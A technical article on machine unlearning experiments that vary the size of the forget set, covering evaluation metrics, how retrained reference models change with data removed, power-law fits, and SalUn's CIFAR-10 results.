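# Varying the size of the forget set in machine unlearning experiments: what happens to forgetting, retained accuracy and test accuracy

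## What a forget-set sweep varies and what it measures

Machine unlearning means altering a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never seen part of its training data. The main motive is privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand that a company erase their personal data, but a model trained on that data may still carry traces of it after the company deletes the stored records. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered a company to delete the data of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms derived from it. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) also mentions using unlearning to remove erroneous examples that hurt performance and to undo biases introduced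 by some of the data.

A deletion request splits the training set $D$ into a forget set $D_f$ and a retain set $D_r$, which holds the remaining examples. The forget fraction is $f = |D_f|/|D|$. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so $f = 10\%$ means forgetting 5,000 images and keeping 45,000. Experimenters usually draw the forget set at random from all the training data (random forgetting), but sometimes they take every example of one or more classes (class-wise forgetting). In a forget-set sweep, they repeat the same unlearning experiment at several values of $f$, such as 1%, 10% and 50%, and plot the model's scores against $f$.

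### The retrained model as the reference

Every such experiment involves three models. The original model is trained on all of $D$. The unlearned model is the result of applying an unlearning method to the original. The retrained model is trained from scratch on only $D_r$, so it cannot have learned anything from the forget set. Retraining is therefore the one sure way to unlearn, but for a large model it can take weeks of computing and cost millions, according to Sekhari and colleagues. Approximate unlearning aims for roughly the same result with less computing, but does not guarantee it.

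Training uses random starting weights and a random data order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights, and comparing the weights of the unlearned and retrained models reveals little about whether unlearning worked. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) therefore define unlearning by the distribution of models over many runs. Models that are trained and then unlearned should follow the same distribution as models that never saw the deleted data. Sekhari and colleagues require only that the two distributions be close. For any set of possible models, the probability of ending up in that set may differ between the two procedures by at most a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ and a small constant $\delta$. Nobody can check either condition directly on a neural network with millions of weights, so experimenters compare a few scores instead.

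Under random forgetting, a model retrained without the forget set classifies those images about as accurately as it classifies test images. A model that has never seen a particular photograph of a cat will usually still call it a cat, because it has learned from thousands of other cats. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, retrained a ResNet-18, a common small image classifier, after removing a random 10% of CIFAR-10. They report "unlearning accuracy", which is 100% minus forget accuracy. The retrained model scored 5.24%, so its accuracy was 94.76% on the forget set, compared with 94.26% on the test set. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder benchmark with 200 classes, accuracy was 63.60% on the forget set, by the same conversion, and 63.67% on the test set. In class-wise forgetting, the retrained model's forget accuracy was zero, because a model that has never seen an airplane has no reason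 to label an image as one.

The target for an unlearning method is the retrained model's forget accuracy. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023), whose metrics much later work adopted, warns that a higher unlearning accuracy is not necessarily better and that closeness to retraining is what counts. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) argues that forgetting should make an example indistinguishable from unseen data, and that many methods merely make the model worse at it. An image still stands out if the model does conspicuously worse on it than on ordinary unseen images. In that paper's comparison, with 1% of CIFAR-10 to forget, AMUN, which unlearns with the help of adversarial examples, lowered forget accuracy to 87.85%, compared with 94.22% for the retrained model.

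### The scores

Three of the scores are plain accuracies. Retain accuracy is the share of retain-set examples that the model classifies correctly:

$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r} \mathbf{1}[\text{the model's prediction for } x \text{ is } y]$$

Forget accuracy (FA) is the same sum over $D_f$, and test accuracy (TA) is the same sum over examples that no model was trained on. In class-wise experiments, Jia and colleagues also leave the forgotten class out of the test set, because a successful deletion would otherwise lower TA and look like a loss of general ability.

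The fourth score comes from a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether an example was in the training data. Most attacks rely on models' tendency to be more confident, with a lower loss, on examples they trained on. Cadet and colleagues, for instance, compute the unlearned model's loss on the forget set and on equally many held-out examples, then fit a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups. If its accuracy is no better than 50%, the classifier can't distinguish them by their losses.

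Papers report the attack's results in different ways. Mirlach and colleagues give the area under its ROC curve, where 50% again means chance. AMUN's overshoot also appears on this measure. Its score of 44.17% means that the attack tended to rank the forgotten images as less likely to be training data than images the model had never seen. Jia and colleagues, and later Fan and colleagues, give the percentage of forget-set examples that the attack classes as non-training data. On that scale the retrained model at $f = 10\%$ scored 12.88%, so the attack classed some 87% of the images as training data although the model had never seen them. The attack is evidently crude, and its raw output means little without the retrained model's figure for comparison. It also does not take the unlearning step into account. Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable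 Per-Sample Bounds*, add an attacker who knows the unlearning algorithm and tries to distinguish examples that the model learned and then unlearned from examples it was never trained on.

To get a single number, most sweeps use the average gap, the mean absolute difference from the retrained model:

$$\text{average gap} = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(|\Delta \mathrm{RA}| + |\Delta \mathrm{FA}| + |\Delta \mathrm{TA}| + |\Delta \mathrm{MIA}|\Big)$$

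Each $\Delta$ is the unlearned model's score minus the retrained model's, in percentage points, so zero is a perfect match. MIA is the membership attack. At $f = 10\%$ on CIFAR-10, Mirlach and colleagues also scored the original model with no unlearning. It differed from the retrained model by 0 points in retain accuracy, 5.72 in forget accuracy, 0.48 in test accuracy and 9.31 on the attack, for an average gap of 3.88. The best method in that comparison had an average gap of 1.46. Only 2.42 points separate it from no unlearning, and a half-point difference between two methods is a substantial part of that.

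The average has other weaknesses. Papers that use different attacks calculate the fourth term differently, so their gaps are not directly comparable. Averages over a dataset can also hide failures on single examples, which matter more than the mean to someone who has asked for one photograph to be deleted. Xiao and colleagues ran unlearning and retraining repeatedly and compared the spread of the model's outputs under each, image by image. Methods with a small gap over the whole dataset still had large gaps on individual images, and the larger those were, the more an attacker could learn about the forgotten data.

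Three simple methods turn up in almost every sweep:

- Fine-tuning continues to train the original model on the retain set alone, in the hope that it will lose the forget set through disuse.
- Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, moving the weights in the direction that increases the loss there.
- Random relabelling gives the forget-set examples random labels and trains the model on those.

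### Why vary the fraction

The most common value of $f$ in the literature is 10%. Cadet and colleagues adopt it for that reason, and *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares methods across four datasets at a fixed 10%. In 2023, Fan and colleagues criticized earlier work for mostly fixing the number of examples to forget, at either one class or a set share of the data. When they varied this number on CIFAR-10, five standard methods that came close to retraining at 10% did not necessarily do so at 50%.

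Real deletion requests also vary in size. Bourtoule and colleagues allow a user to withdraw a single record or a set of them. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), which studies models that judge how engaged a person is, removes all the data of one, three or five people at a time. A company that loses its licence to a data source would have to remove far more. *ZK-APEX* (2025), which attaches cryptographic proofs to unlearning on personalized models, uses a forget set of 2.6% by default but also tests sizes up to 20% because requests may be substantially larger. The personalized model's accuracy stayed within 1% of the retrained reference up to 20%, but forgetting became noticeably weaker at 20%.

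There is also a mathematical reason to expect trouble. Cadet and colleagues write the assumption into their problem statement: the forget set is much smaller than the training set. Influence unlearning, a method in several of these comparisons, shows why this matters. Ordinary training gives each of the $N$ examples the weight $1/N$ in the loss. Deleting the forget set changes the forgotten examples' weight to zero and everyone else's to $1/((1-f)N)$. Jia and colleagues estimate the resulting shift in the model's parameters $\theta$ as

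$$\Delta\theta \approx H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L\!\left(\tfrac{1}{N} - w,\ \theta_o\right)$$

where $w$ holds the new weights, $L$ is the loss weighted by its first argument, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The gradient and $H$ both belong to the original model $\theta_o$. The formula is an extrapolation from the place where training ended. At $f = 1\%$ each retained example gains about 1% in weight, which is a short step. At $f = 50\%$ every retained weight doubles and half the terms in the loss vanish, and there is little reason to trust the slope at the starting point over such a distance. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) reaches a similar expectation from its own theory, in which the number of forgotten examples enters the optimization directly. On CIFAR-10 one of its two variants did drift further from the retrained model as the forget set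 grew.

### How much can go, and how much people ask for

Theorists have a name for the limit that a sweep is feeling for. Sekhari and colleagues define the deletion capacity of a learning and unlearning procedure as the largest number of examples it can remove while the loss on fresh data stays within a fixed margin of the best achievable:

$$\max\Big\{\,m \;:\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|U|\le m} L_{\text{test}}(\theta_u) - L^*\Big] \le 0.01\Big\}$$

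$U$ is the set of deleted examples, $\theta_u$ is the model after unlearning them, and $L^*$ is the lowest test loss that any model of the given type can reach. The procedure must also satisfy the near-equality condition above. The inner maximum makes this a worst-case measure, since it assumes that the deleted examples are the ones whose removal does the most damage.

For convex losses, which have no false minima, one algorithm can delete on the order of $n/d^{1/4}$ of $n$ examples, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Methods based on differential privacy, which limits every example's influence in advance regardless of which ones will be deleted, can delete only about $n/d^{1/2}$. With 10,000 parameters and ignoring constants, the algorithm can delete a tenth of the data, while the differentially private methods can delete a hundredth. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential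 Privacy* (2023) addresses the wide gap that remained between the upper and lower bounds for the differentially private methods. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so these formulas can't be used to predict the forget-set size at which a ResNet will break down.

A toy case in the same paper shows why the choice of deleted data matters when reading a sweep. Suppose the data are fair coin flips, recorded as ones and zeros, and the model is their average, with squared error as the loss. Exact unlearning only requires subtracting the deleted values and renormalizing. If all the deletion requests are for ones, then after a fraction $f$ of the data is deleted, the average of the rest is about $(0.5 - f)/(1 - f)$. The excess test loss is the square of that average's distance from 0.5, and it reaches 0.01 when $f$ is one sixth. Random deletions would leave the average near 0.5 for almost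 any $f$. Unlearning is exact in both cases, so the damage comes entirely from which data are missing. Sekhari and colleagues prove a general version: for some problems, deletion capacity cannot exceed a fixed fraction of the data, below 100%, even if the algorithm has access to every retained example. A sweep with random forget sets therefore tests a less demanding limit than deletion capacity.

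*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) later divided deletion capacity into two measures. Utility deletion capacity is the number of examples that can be deleted before the error exceeds a bound, and computational deletion capacity is the number that can be deleted within a given time budget. The second matters because beyond some number of deletions one may as well retrain.

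Bourtoule and colleagues worked out how many deletion requests their method, SISA, can handle before it stops saving time over full retraining. Their figures show that a 50% forget set is far larger than an ordinary privacy request. SISA divides the training data into shards and trains one model on each, adding the data in slices and saving the model after every slice. The models vote on each prediction. When a deletion request arrives, only the model whose shard holds the example needs retraining, and only from the last save before that example was added. This unlearns exactly, but it saves time only when requests are few. With 20 shards, sharding saved time for requests covering up to 0.075% of the data, and slicing did so up to 0.003%. The main experiments used 8 requests on a dataset of 250,000 purchase records, 18 on about 600,000 images of house numbers and 39 on the 1.28 million images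 of ImageNet, each about 0.003% of the total.

Most forget-set sweeps remove a far larger share of the data than people actually ask to have deleted. Bourtoule and colleagues cite work that put real requests at around one millionth of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, that would be a twentieth of one image, while the smallest setting in most sweeps, 1%, is 500 images. Results at 50%, which is 500,000 times the share in real requests, have no bearing on whether a company can honour a few users' requests. They are stress tests, with some relevance to bulk removals such as a withdrawn data source.

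### What else moves when f moves

A sweep over forget-set size also changes at least four other variables. The most obvious is the size of the retain set. Raising the forget set from 1% to 50% of the CIFAR-10 training set cuts the retain set from 49,500 images to 25,000, and many methods use the retain set to repair the damage they do to the model. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) varied the number of retained examples available for fine-tuning and found that both methods it tested ended up further from the retrained model on every metric as that number fell. That experiment differs from a sweep, where the retrained model loses the same data. Still, some of the apparent difficulty of forgetting more data could come from having less data for repair.

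The retrained model used as the reference also changes with the size of the forget set. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes, in a sweep up to 40%, that retraining from scratch inevitably loses some accuracy as the retain set shrinks. In the experiments of Mirlach and colleagues, this loss raised the average gap between the original and retrained models from 3.88 at 10% to 4.79 at 50%, although the original model was unchanged. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* identifies people whose data seem to harm the model, so the retrained model may improve at first as they are removed. It therefore advises reading unlearning results relative to the retrained model's trend.

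The amount of computation also changes with $f$, because experimenters usually fix the number of passes over the data. As $f$ grows, a method that trains on the retain set makes fewer updates, and one that trains on the forget set makes more.

Finally, a sweep changes the number of examples behind each score. Mirlach and colleagues set aside a tenth of CIFAR-10 for tuning and took their fractions of the remaining 45,000 images, so their 1% forget set had 450. For an accuracy near 94%, randomly sampling 450 images is enough to produce a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 0.35 for 4,500 images. The retrained model's forget accuracy varied by 1.24 points between runs at 1% and by 0.38 at 10%. Three runs per setting are too few to read much into how closely these figures agree, but the size of the effect is clear. Since the original and retrained models are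 less than six points apart in forget accuracy, noise of more than a point can easily change the ranking of methods at 1%.

A reported percentage can also differ from $f$ as defined above. Mirlach and colleagues held back another 4,500 images from training to use as examples of unseen data, which left 40,500 in the original model's training set. Their 50% setting removes 22,500 of those images, so $f$ is 56%.

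## How retraining from scratch changes as more data is removed

A sweep over retrained models involves no unlearning and shows only how a network changes when it is trained on less data. It matters because every other curve in the experiment is measured by its distance from this one, and the retrained model's scores change considerably between $f = 10\%$ and $f = 50\%$.

Fan and colleagues retrained with five different fractions of the data removed, making 182 passes over the retain set each time. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (50,000 similar training photographs in 100 classes) and on SVHN (digits cropped from photographs of house numbers). Forget accuracy is 100% minus their "unlearning accuracy". The membership score is the percentage of forget-set images that their attack classifies as non-training data.

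| Dataset | Score of the retrained model (%) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | 94.26 | 94.10 | 92.78 | 92.52 | 91.72 |
| | Forget accuracy | 94.76 | 94.69 | 93.36 | 92.99 | 92.09 |
| | Membership score | 12.88 | 13.30 | 14.60 | 18.37 | 19.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | Test accuracy | 74.13 | 73.88 | 70.91 | 69.87 | 67.22 |
| | Forget accuracy | 73.53 | 73.16 | 71.48 | 69.93 | 67.31 |
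| | Membership score | 51.00 | 52.41 | 52.24 | 58.06 | 61.15 |
| SVHN | Test accuracy | 95.56 | 95.50 | 95.28 | 95.22 | 95.13 |
| | Forget accuracy | 94.96 | 95.12 | 95.07 | 94.94 | 94.73 |
| | Membership score | 16.27 | 15.66 | 15.32 | 16.64 | 17.48 |

Retain accuracy is missing from the table because it hardly changes. It was 100.00% at every fraction on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and between 99.97% and 99.99% on CIFAR-100.

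As the forget fraction increases from the first column to the last, test accuracy falls by 2.54 points on CIFAR-10, 6.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.43 on SVHN. The CIFAR-100 drop is sixteen times the SVHN drop. Accuracy falls most on Tiny ImageNet, where Mirlach and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 and its test accuracy went from 58.30% at 10% forgetting to 49.33% at 50%.

### A learning curve read backwards

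When the forget set is chosen at random, the retain set is a random sample of the original training data, so retraining from scratch is the same as training on a smaller dataset. Plotting the retrained model's test accuracy against $f$ therefore gives an ordinary learning curve (accuracy against the amount of training data) with the horizontal axis reversed.

Learning curves often follow a power law, at least over a limited range. If $N$ is the number of training examples and $E$ the test error, then

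$$E(N) = a\,N^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the task, the network and the training recipe. Doubling the data divides the error by $2^b$. This is an empirical regularity, and nothing guarantees that a given network will obey it. Since $N = (1-f)\,|D|$, the same law in terms of the forget fraction is

$$E(f) = E(0)\,(1-f)^{-b}$$

Two points are enough to estimate $b$. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model had an error of 5.74% with 45,000 images and 8.28% with 25,000:

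$$b = \frac{\ln(8.28/5.74)}{\ln(45{,}000/25{,}000)} = \frac{0.366}{0.588} \approx 0.62$$

The law then predicts the error at the fractions in between. At 30% forgetting, 35,000 images remain, and the predicted error is $5.74 \times (45/35)^{0.62} \approx 6.7\%$. The observed error was 7.22%. The next table makes the same comparison for all three datasets, with each curve fitted to its two end points.

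| Dataset | $b$ | Error at 20%: predicted / observed | Error at 30%: predicted / observed | Error at 40%: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 6.18 / 5.90 | 6.71 / 7.22 | 7.39 / 7.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.40 | 27.13 / 26.12 | 28.63 / 29.09 | 30.46 / 30.13 |
| SVHN | 0.16 | 4.52 / 4.50 | 4.62 / 4.72 | 4.73 / 4.78 |

The law matches the overall shape of the curve but misses some of the detail. Over ten trials on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.02 points at 10% forgetting and 0.31 at 50%, so a miss of half a point at 30% is rather large. Error barely rises between 10% and 20% forgetting, rises sharply by the 30% mark, levels off, and rises sharply again by 50%. The same pattern appears on CIFAR-100, and again when Fan and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 with VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Independent noise would be unlikely to repeat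 the same pattern, so something about the runs may have differed from one fraction to the next. The half-point bump in the reference curve at 30% is not evidence that anything special happens at that fraction.

The results of Mirlach and colleagues provide a separate check. Their retain sets are smaller than the forget percentages alone imply, because they also held images back for tuning and for comparison. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the retain sets have 40,050 images at the 1% setting, 36,000 at 10% and 18,000 at 50%. The Tiny ImageNet retain sets are twice as large. Going from 10% to 50% therefore halves the training data, whereas in the sweep by Fan and colleagues it removes 44%. In the table below, $b$ is calculated from the 10% and 50% settings, and the last column gives the test accuracy at 1% predicted from $b$. Swin-T is a small vision transformer with about 28 million parameters,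 compared with 11 million for ResNet-18.

| Network and dataset | Test / forget accuracy at 1% | At 10% | At 50% | $b$ | Predicted test accuracy at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.34 / 94.22 | 93.81 / 94.28 | 90.31 / 90.89 | 0.65 | 94.22 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.33 / 75.18 | 74.36 / 75.59 | 65.77 / 65.81 | 0.42 | 75.47 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 59.54 / 58.52 | 58.30 / 58.57 | 49.33 / 49.35 | 0.28 | 59.53 |
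| Swin-T, Tiny ImageNet | 60.89 / 61.48 | 59.27 / 59.54 | 47.95 / 48.34 | 0.35 | 60.78 |

All four predictions are within 0.15 points of the observed test accuracy. The exponents for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.65 and 0.42, are also close to the 0.62 and 0.40 from the other sweep, although different people ran it with a different training recipe. Using the nominal 90% and 50% as the amounts of data kept would have given exponents of 0.76 and 0.49, and the two papers would have seemed to disagree.

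The size of the fall in accuracy depends on the starting error as well as on $b$. CIFAR-100 has a smaller exponent than CIFAR-10, so its error grows by a smaller proportion, 27% against 44%. But its error starts at 25.87%, so a 27% increase is about 7 percentage points. Because it has 100 classes, CIFAR-100 also has few images per class, about 450 at 10% forgetting and 250 at 50%, compared with 4,500 and 2,500 on CIFAR-10.

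The curve also steepens as $f$ grows. According to the CIFAR-10 fit, deleting the first 10% of the data lowers test accuracy by about 0.4 points, and going from 40% to 50% lowers it by about 0.9. Deleting 1% lowers it by only 0.03 points, far too little to detect with 10,000 test images. An unlearning method that leaves test accuracy unchanged will therefore practically match the retrained model's test accuracy at 1%, but not at 50%.

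SVHN's exponent is so low that the curve is nearly flat. Digits may simply need fewer examples than animals and vehicles do. Another possibility is that part of the error is out of reach of any amount of data, because some images are blurred or carry the wrong label. The law would then need a constant term,

$$E(N) = E_\infty + a\,N^{-b}$$

and a fit without that term would give too small an exponent. Such a floor would also make the fitted exponent grow as the data shrinks. That did happen with the Swin-T that Fan and colleagues retrained, whose error rose from 22.01% at 10% forgetting to 30.05% at 50%. The exponent between neighbouring fractions went from 0.41 at the start of the sweep to 0.71 at the end. Five points can't establish the cause, but they are a good reason not to extend a two-point fit to 70% or 90% forgetting.

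Because the number of passes is fixed at 182, a network retrained on less data also makes fewer updates. It processes 8.2 million images in training at 10% forgetting and only 4.6 million at 50%. The reduction in updates probably matters less than the reduction in data, since the network fits its whole retain set in both cases, but these experiments don't separate the two effects.

Training recipes also differ between papers. Xiao and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images and reached 93.84% test accuracy, while the model in the first table reached 92.52% with the same number of images. That 1.3-point difference is half the drop in test accuracy as the forget set grows from 10% to 50% of the data, so joining reference points from different papers into one curve would be a mistake.

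### Why forget accuracy follows test accuracy

In both tables, the retrained model's forget accuracy follows its test accuracy down, as it must under random forgetting. If the training and test images are independent draws from the same source, the forget set is simply a second test set for this model, and both accuracies estimate its accuracy on new images:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FA} \mid \theta_r] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TA} \mid \theta_r]$$

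Here $\theta_r$ stands for the retrained model. Any difference between the two is sampling noise, with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{|D_f|} + \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\right)}$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this comes to 0.4 points at 10% forgetting and 0.3 at 50%. On CIFAR-100, where $p$ is lower, it is 0.8 and 0.6.

The first table is consistent with this, since the two accuracies differ by at most 0.72 points on any of the three datasets. In the sweep by Mirlach and colleagues, the largest difference is 1.23 points, on CIFAR-100 at 10%, and most are below 0.6. Xiao and colleagues found an even closer match on ImageNet, with 71.27% accuracy on the forget set and 71.26% on the test set.

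The same holds for language models. Xiao and colleagues also retrained GPT-2, a small language model, on part of a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) the model is in effect choosing among. Lower is better. Perplexity was 63.73 on the forgotten passages and 63.72 on the test passages.

A small systematic difference remains between forget accuracy and test accuracy. In the first table, forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.37 to 0.59 points above test accuracy at all five fractions, and on SVHN it is below at all five. The fractions are not independent checks, because they share the same test images, and a slightly hard test set lowers test accuracy every time. The CIFAR-10 test set does seem slightly hard, since Mirlach and colleagues found differences of 0.47 and 0.58 points in the same direction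 at 10% and 50%. An unlearned model whose forget accuracy is half a point above its test accuracy may therefore match a model retrained from scratch.

The argument relies on random selection and fails when someone picks unusually hard or easy examples.

On CIFAR-10, the retrained model's "unlearning accuracy" rises from 5.24% to 7.91% over the sweep because the model has become a worse classifier. The figure is the model's ordinary test error, so its rise does not indicate more thorough forgetting, though it can look that way in published tables. The target for forget accuracy falls by the same amount, from 94.76% to 92.09%, and an unlearning method has to match the lower target.

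### Why retain accuracy stays flat, and when it would not

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million adjustable parameters and at most 45,000 images to fit in this sweep. After 182 passes it classifies all of them correctly, including atypical images that it can only memorize. Removing images makes the rest easier to fit, so retain accuracy stays at or near 100% while test accuracy falls. The only visible dip in retain accuracy among Fan and colleagues' retrained models is for Swin-T, which scores 99.48% at 40% forgetting and 100.00% at 50%.

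The retain term is the easiest of the four terms in the average gap to interpret. The retrained model's retain accuracy stays at 100% as more data is removed, so any shortfall in an unlearned model's retain accuracy is damage that the unlearning method caused and did not repair.

A network that does not fit all its training data would behave differently. The ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues retrained on ImageNet, with 90 passes over roughly 436,000 images, had a retain accuracy of only 89.45%. Their GPT-2 had a perplexity of 56.86 on the retained text, not far below its 63.72 on the test text. In such cases retain accuracy could change in either direction with $f$. Fewer examples are easier to memorize, which should raise it, but with a fixed number of passes they also mean fewer updates, which should lower it. The paper has only one forget fraction for each dataset, so its results don't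 show which effect is larger.

In the extreme case, a model sees each training example only once, as large language models more or less do in their initial training. It has little chance to memorize most of its examples, so its retain accuracy should be close to its test accuracy, and both should fall as more data is removed.

### Why the membership score drifts

As more data is removed, the retrained model's membership score rises from 12.88% to 19.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.00% to 61.15% on CIFAR-100. A network trained on less data is unsure of, or wrong about, more of the images it has not seen, so a confidence-based attack classifies more of them as non-training images. The rise can't mean that more of the forget set's influence has gone, because the retrained model never trained on the forget set.

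The figures support this explanation fairly well. The ratio of the membership score to the error on the forget set is nearly constant within each dataset: 2.2 to 2.6 on CIFAR-10, 1.8 to 2.0 on CIFAR-100, and 3.1 to 3.3 on SVHN. It stays between 1.7 and 1.8 with VGG-16, and between 1.3 and 1.4 with Swin-T. In the retrained models, the score is therefore roughly test error multiplied by a constant. Three of the four reference values in the average gap (test accuracy, forget accuracy and membership score) follow the same learning curve.

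The ranking score that Mirlach and colleagues use avoids most of this drift because it compares the forget set with other unseen images. When the retrained model's confidence drops, it drops on both groups, so the ranking hardly changes. Across their four combinations of network and dataset and all three fractions, the retrained model scored between 49.28% and 50.71%, where 50% is chance.

Even this measure changes with the size of the forget set for models that did train on that set. The original CIFAR-10 model, with no unlearning, scored 59.50% at the 10% setting and 56.42% at 50%, although the model was the same in both cases. The drop probably comes from how the attack works. It compares the model's confidence in an image with that of four other models trained only on the retain set. At 50% forgetting, those four are much weaker, so the original model is also more confident than they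 are about images it did not train on, and high confidence no longer singles out training data. A simpler attack that uses only the original model's loss scored 59.51% and 59.39% at the same two settings.

These shifts can be large enough to produce a trend on their own. Take a model whose scores stay exactly the same from 10% to 50% forgetting, with both accuracies above the retrained model's and a membership score below it, as one would expect of a model that has forgotten very little. Using the reference values of Fan and colleagues for CIFAR-10, its average gap grows by

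$$\frac{0 + 2.67 + 2.54 + 6.41}{4} \approx 2.9 \text{ points}$$

where the terms are the changes in the retrained model's retain accuracy, forget accuracy, test accuracy and membership score. More than half of the growth comes from the membership score. The same calculation gives 5.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on SVHN.

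## The SalUn experiments: removing 10% to 50% of the training images

The retraining figures above come from SalUn, the paper that made it common to test unlearning at both 10% and 50%. Fan and colleagues wrote it partly in response to earlier work that kept the size of the forget set fixed. Jia and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SalUn, had tested random forgetting only at 10%. Fan and colleagues kept that study's dataset, network and four scores, but increased the forget set from 10% to 50% of the CIFAR-10 training images in steps of ten percentage points.

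At each forget-set size, Fan and colleagues compared nine approximate methods with a retrained ResNet-18. Their main comparison gives the results at 10% and 50%, averaged over ten trials, and an appendix gives the results for the sizes in between. They repeated the sweep on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and with VGG-16 and Swin-T networks. They concluded that forgetting 50% is harder for every method than forgetting 10%, but that their method, SalUn, stays effective.

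Many later papers borrowed the design. *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the same two fractions and the same average gap. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) adds 5%, and *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) tests 30% and 50%. In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran the CIFAR-10 test at 10% and 50% with five random seeds, which helps check the original numbers.

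### How SalUn works

SalUn is random relabelling with half of the network's weights frozen. It begins by computing the gradient of the loss on the forget set at the original model's weights $\theta_o$:

$$g = \nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f} \ell(\theta;\, x, y)\,\Big|_{\theta=\theta_o}$$

If a weight has a large gradient, a small change to it would alter the loss on the forgotten images a lot. SalUn calls such weights salient and builds a mask from them, with $m_i = 1$ if $|g_i| \ge \gamma$ and $m_i = 0$ otherwise. By default, the threshold $\gamma$ is the median of $|g_i|$, so half the weights can be updated.

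Every image in the forget set then gets a random wrong label. SalUn mixes these images with the correctly labelled retain set and trains for ten passes, using the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla_\theta L)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the loss on the current batch and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Wherever the mask is zero, the weight keeps its original value. (The paper's formula for the objective mentions only the relabelled images, but its pseudocode includes the retain set, and the run times discussed below fit the pseudocode.)

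The idea is that a network is partly modular, so one can change the weights that matter for the forgotten images and leave the rest alone. To support this, Fan and colleagues compare random relabelling with and without the mask. At 10% forgetting on CIFAR-10, the mask cuts the average gap from 7.15 to 1.15. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the membership score, which falls from 37.36% to 14.39%, against 12.88% for the retrained model. Without the mask, relabelling leaves most of the forgotten images correctly classified but apparently with low confidence, which makes them stand out.

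In the main comparison, the three accuracy terms of the gap add up to 4.14 points for SalUn and 4.13 for plain relabelling when 10% of the images are removed. At 50%, they add up to 7.16 and 3.97. SalUn's lead over plain relabelling, the method it is built on, therefore depends entirely on one membership attack.

It is also unclear whether the choice of weights produces the lead. Fan and colleagues searched for learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1 for plain relabelling and between 0.0005 and 0.05 for SalUn, so the two may differ in more than the mask. A cleaner test would hold everything else fixed and also try a random mask of the same size. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) did this for class-wise forgetting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The salient mask, a random mask and no mask gave statistically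 equivalent results when the researchers tried to recover the forgotten class from the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, all three left the class about 52 points more recoverable than retraining did. Roughly 92% of the squared gradient was already in the last layers before any mask was applied, so the choice of weights made little difference. Because this test covered whole classes and internal features, it does not rule out an effect on membership scores under random forgetting. But the 7.15 and 1.15 can't be taken as a measurement of what the mask does.

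### The CIFAR-10 results at all five fractions

Four of the nine methods appeared earlier: fine-tuning, gradient ascent, random relabelling and influence unlearning. The $\ell_1$-sparse method, from Jia and colleagues, is fine-tuning with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes unimportant weights towards zero. Boundary shrink and boundary expanding move the decision boundary so that the classifier no longer puts the forgotten images in their old class. SalUn-soft replaces the all-or-nothing mask with a penalty on how far the weights move.

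The table gives the average gap to the retrained model. Where the main comparison and the appendix give different numbers, the cell shows both, with the number from the main comparison first.

| Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.78 | 3.85 | 5.16 | 5.88 | 6.79 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.12 | 4.33 | 5.32 | 6.38 | 7.15 |
| Random relabelling | 7.15 | 4.65 | 4.70 | 5.54 | 6.65 / 4.95 |
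| Influence unlearning | 4.06 | 4.08 | 4.24 | 5.60 | 5.36 |
| Boundary expanding | 2.76 | 4.29 | 4.82 | 2.62 | 3.72 |
| Boundary shrink | 2.67 | 4.25 | 4.93 | 2.95 | 8.13 |
| $\ell_1$-sparse | 2.26 | 2.46 | 2.63 | 4.26 | 5.72 |
| SalUn-soft | 2.19 | 2.86 | 4.73 | 5.45 | 4.30 |
| SalUn | 1.13 / 1.15 | 1.11 | 1.76 | 2.78 | 1.92 / 2.65 |

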